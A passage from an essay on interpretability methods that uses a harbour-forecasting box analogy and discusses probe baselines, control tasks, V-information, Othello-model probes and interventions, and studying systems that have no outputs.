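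Gekhman and colleagues also tested only three external methods, although hidden knowledge by definition requires the internal method to beat *every* external one. They trained the probe on about 2,000 labelled questions but gave the external methods no such training. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how much this difference in training can matter when a model has to choose between verdicts. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters got only 50.0% right, although the scores from which it chose its answers separated the classes 75% as well as the best probe direction did. The scores were biased towards one answer, and correcting this bias with a single number, fitted on other kinds of problem, raised accuracy to 81.0%.

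In that case, the model's outputs did reflect the knowledge, but the threshold was set too high for them to reach. A threshold set too high can't fully explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same number to all of them leaves the order unchanged. But it is a good reason to try simple corrections to a model's outputs before concluding that it knows something only a probe can reveal.

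### Whether what a probe reads is knowledge

A probe that predicts something from a system's internal states may have learned to do so itself, so its success doesn't show that the system knows it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict the labels from the model's hidden states, which it could do well only by memorising which label went with which word. They therefore judged a probe by how much better it did on the real task than on the control task.

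An engineer could do the same with the harbour box by assigning each ferry a made-up colour and training a probe to read the colour of whichever ferry was in view. The box has no information about these colours. If the probe learns the colours as well as it learns real arrival times, it could have learned the arrival times by itself too, so its success with arrival times proves little about the box.

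The opposite mistake is to use a probe that is too weak. Suppose the box stores two digits, each 0 or 1, and the tide is high exactly when the digits differ. Each digit by itself is unrelated to the tide. A probe that can only take a weighted sum of the digits will do no better than guessing, while one that can compare them will always be right. Ordinary mutual information between the digits and the tide is 1 bit, whoever reads them. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues defined a measure that depends on the reader:

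I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the internal state, Y is what we want to predict from it, and V is the set of prediction methods the reader can use. H_V is the average uncertainty about Y that remains with the best of those methods. In this example, the measure is 0 bits for the weighted sum and 1 bit for the comparison. The measure makes precise the suggestion that a map holds more knowledge for a navigator than raw video does. By this measure, calculation can increase usable information, even though it can't increase mutual information.

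Studies of the board game Othello showed that what researchers find inside a model depends on the probe they use and what they look for. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves. The model was never shown a board or trained to win. Simple probes had trouble reading from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white piece, but more powerful ones did well. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a simple probe worked if they used it to read whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A piece's colour depends on both which of the two it belongs to and whose turn it is, much as the tide in the example depends on two digits together.

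A probe can still find information that a system does not use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence of this, and of probes that succeed by exploiting superficial cues, and so supports going beyond accuracy scores. To test whether their model used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed some of its hidden states in mid-game, as if a piece had changed colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. According to Richens and Everitt, they did so even for boards unlike any in the training data. The board representation was therefore helping to produce the predictions, which a high probe score alone could not have shown.

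Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that such tests risk circularity, because assuming that a system will respond sensibly when we alter its internal states is in effect assuming that it has a causal model. The warning is fair, but researchers who alter the states and observe a sensible response have not assumed one. The greater risk is misinterpreting a negative result. If altering a state has no effect on a model's predictions, the state may represent nothing, or it may represent something accurately that the model didn't use on that occasion.

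### Testing a machine that has no outputs

Nearly all these methods rely on outputs at some stage. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model had answered correctly, because they wanted examples where it likely knew the answer. They also took the wrong answers from its outputs. Li and colleagues could tell that they had changed the board representation correctly because the predicted moves changed to match. Researchers use outputs because training made them accurate, which provides a check that doesn't depend on the probe, much as ordinary speakers could check Putnam's decoder.

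Deleting the Othello model's final step would leave it with no output. Its other calculations would be unchanged, so the probes would still work. Researchers could also alter an early hidden state and check whether later ones changed to match, but they would already know which states to examine from their work on the complete model.

An engineer studying a box that never had outputs has to look for evidence inside it. She can label its internal states with tide heights and arrival times from the harbour's records, train a probe to predict those labels from the states, and use control tasks to rule out a probe that learns the answers itself instead of reading them from the states. She can also apply Chalmers's test, altering one part and checking whether the others change as they should. These methods require instruments that can reach the circuits, and internal states simple enough for her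 to read.

She should also compare what she reads with what the box has received. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of both outputs and hidden states for rarely checking what data a model was trained on. If the box has received the same combination of wind and tide many times, a correct internal forecast may be only a memory of an earlier morning. If the combination is new, the forecast is better evidence that the box has learned how wind and tide affect the ferry.

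The hardest things to find are those the engineer has never thought of. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, argues that an assessor can't rank another intelligence both accurately and efficiently unless the two are cognitively close. That may be too strong as a general rule, since we can measure a chess program's strength by its results without thinking as it does. But a silent system gives us no results to measure. If the box has discovered a pattern in the currents that no sailor has noticed, a probe for tides and ferries may miss it. If the box had a display, the engineer could see that its forecasts were better than hers and would know there was something left to look for.
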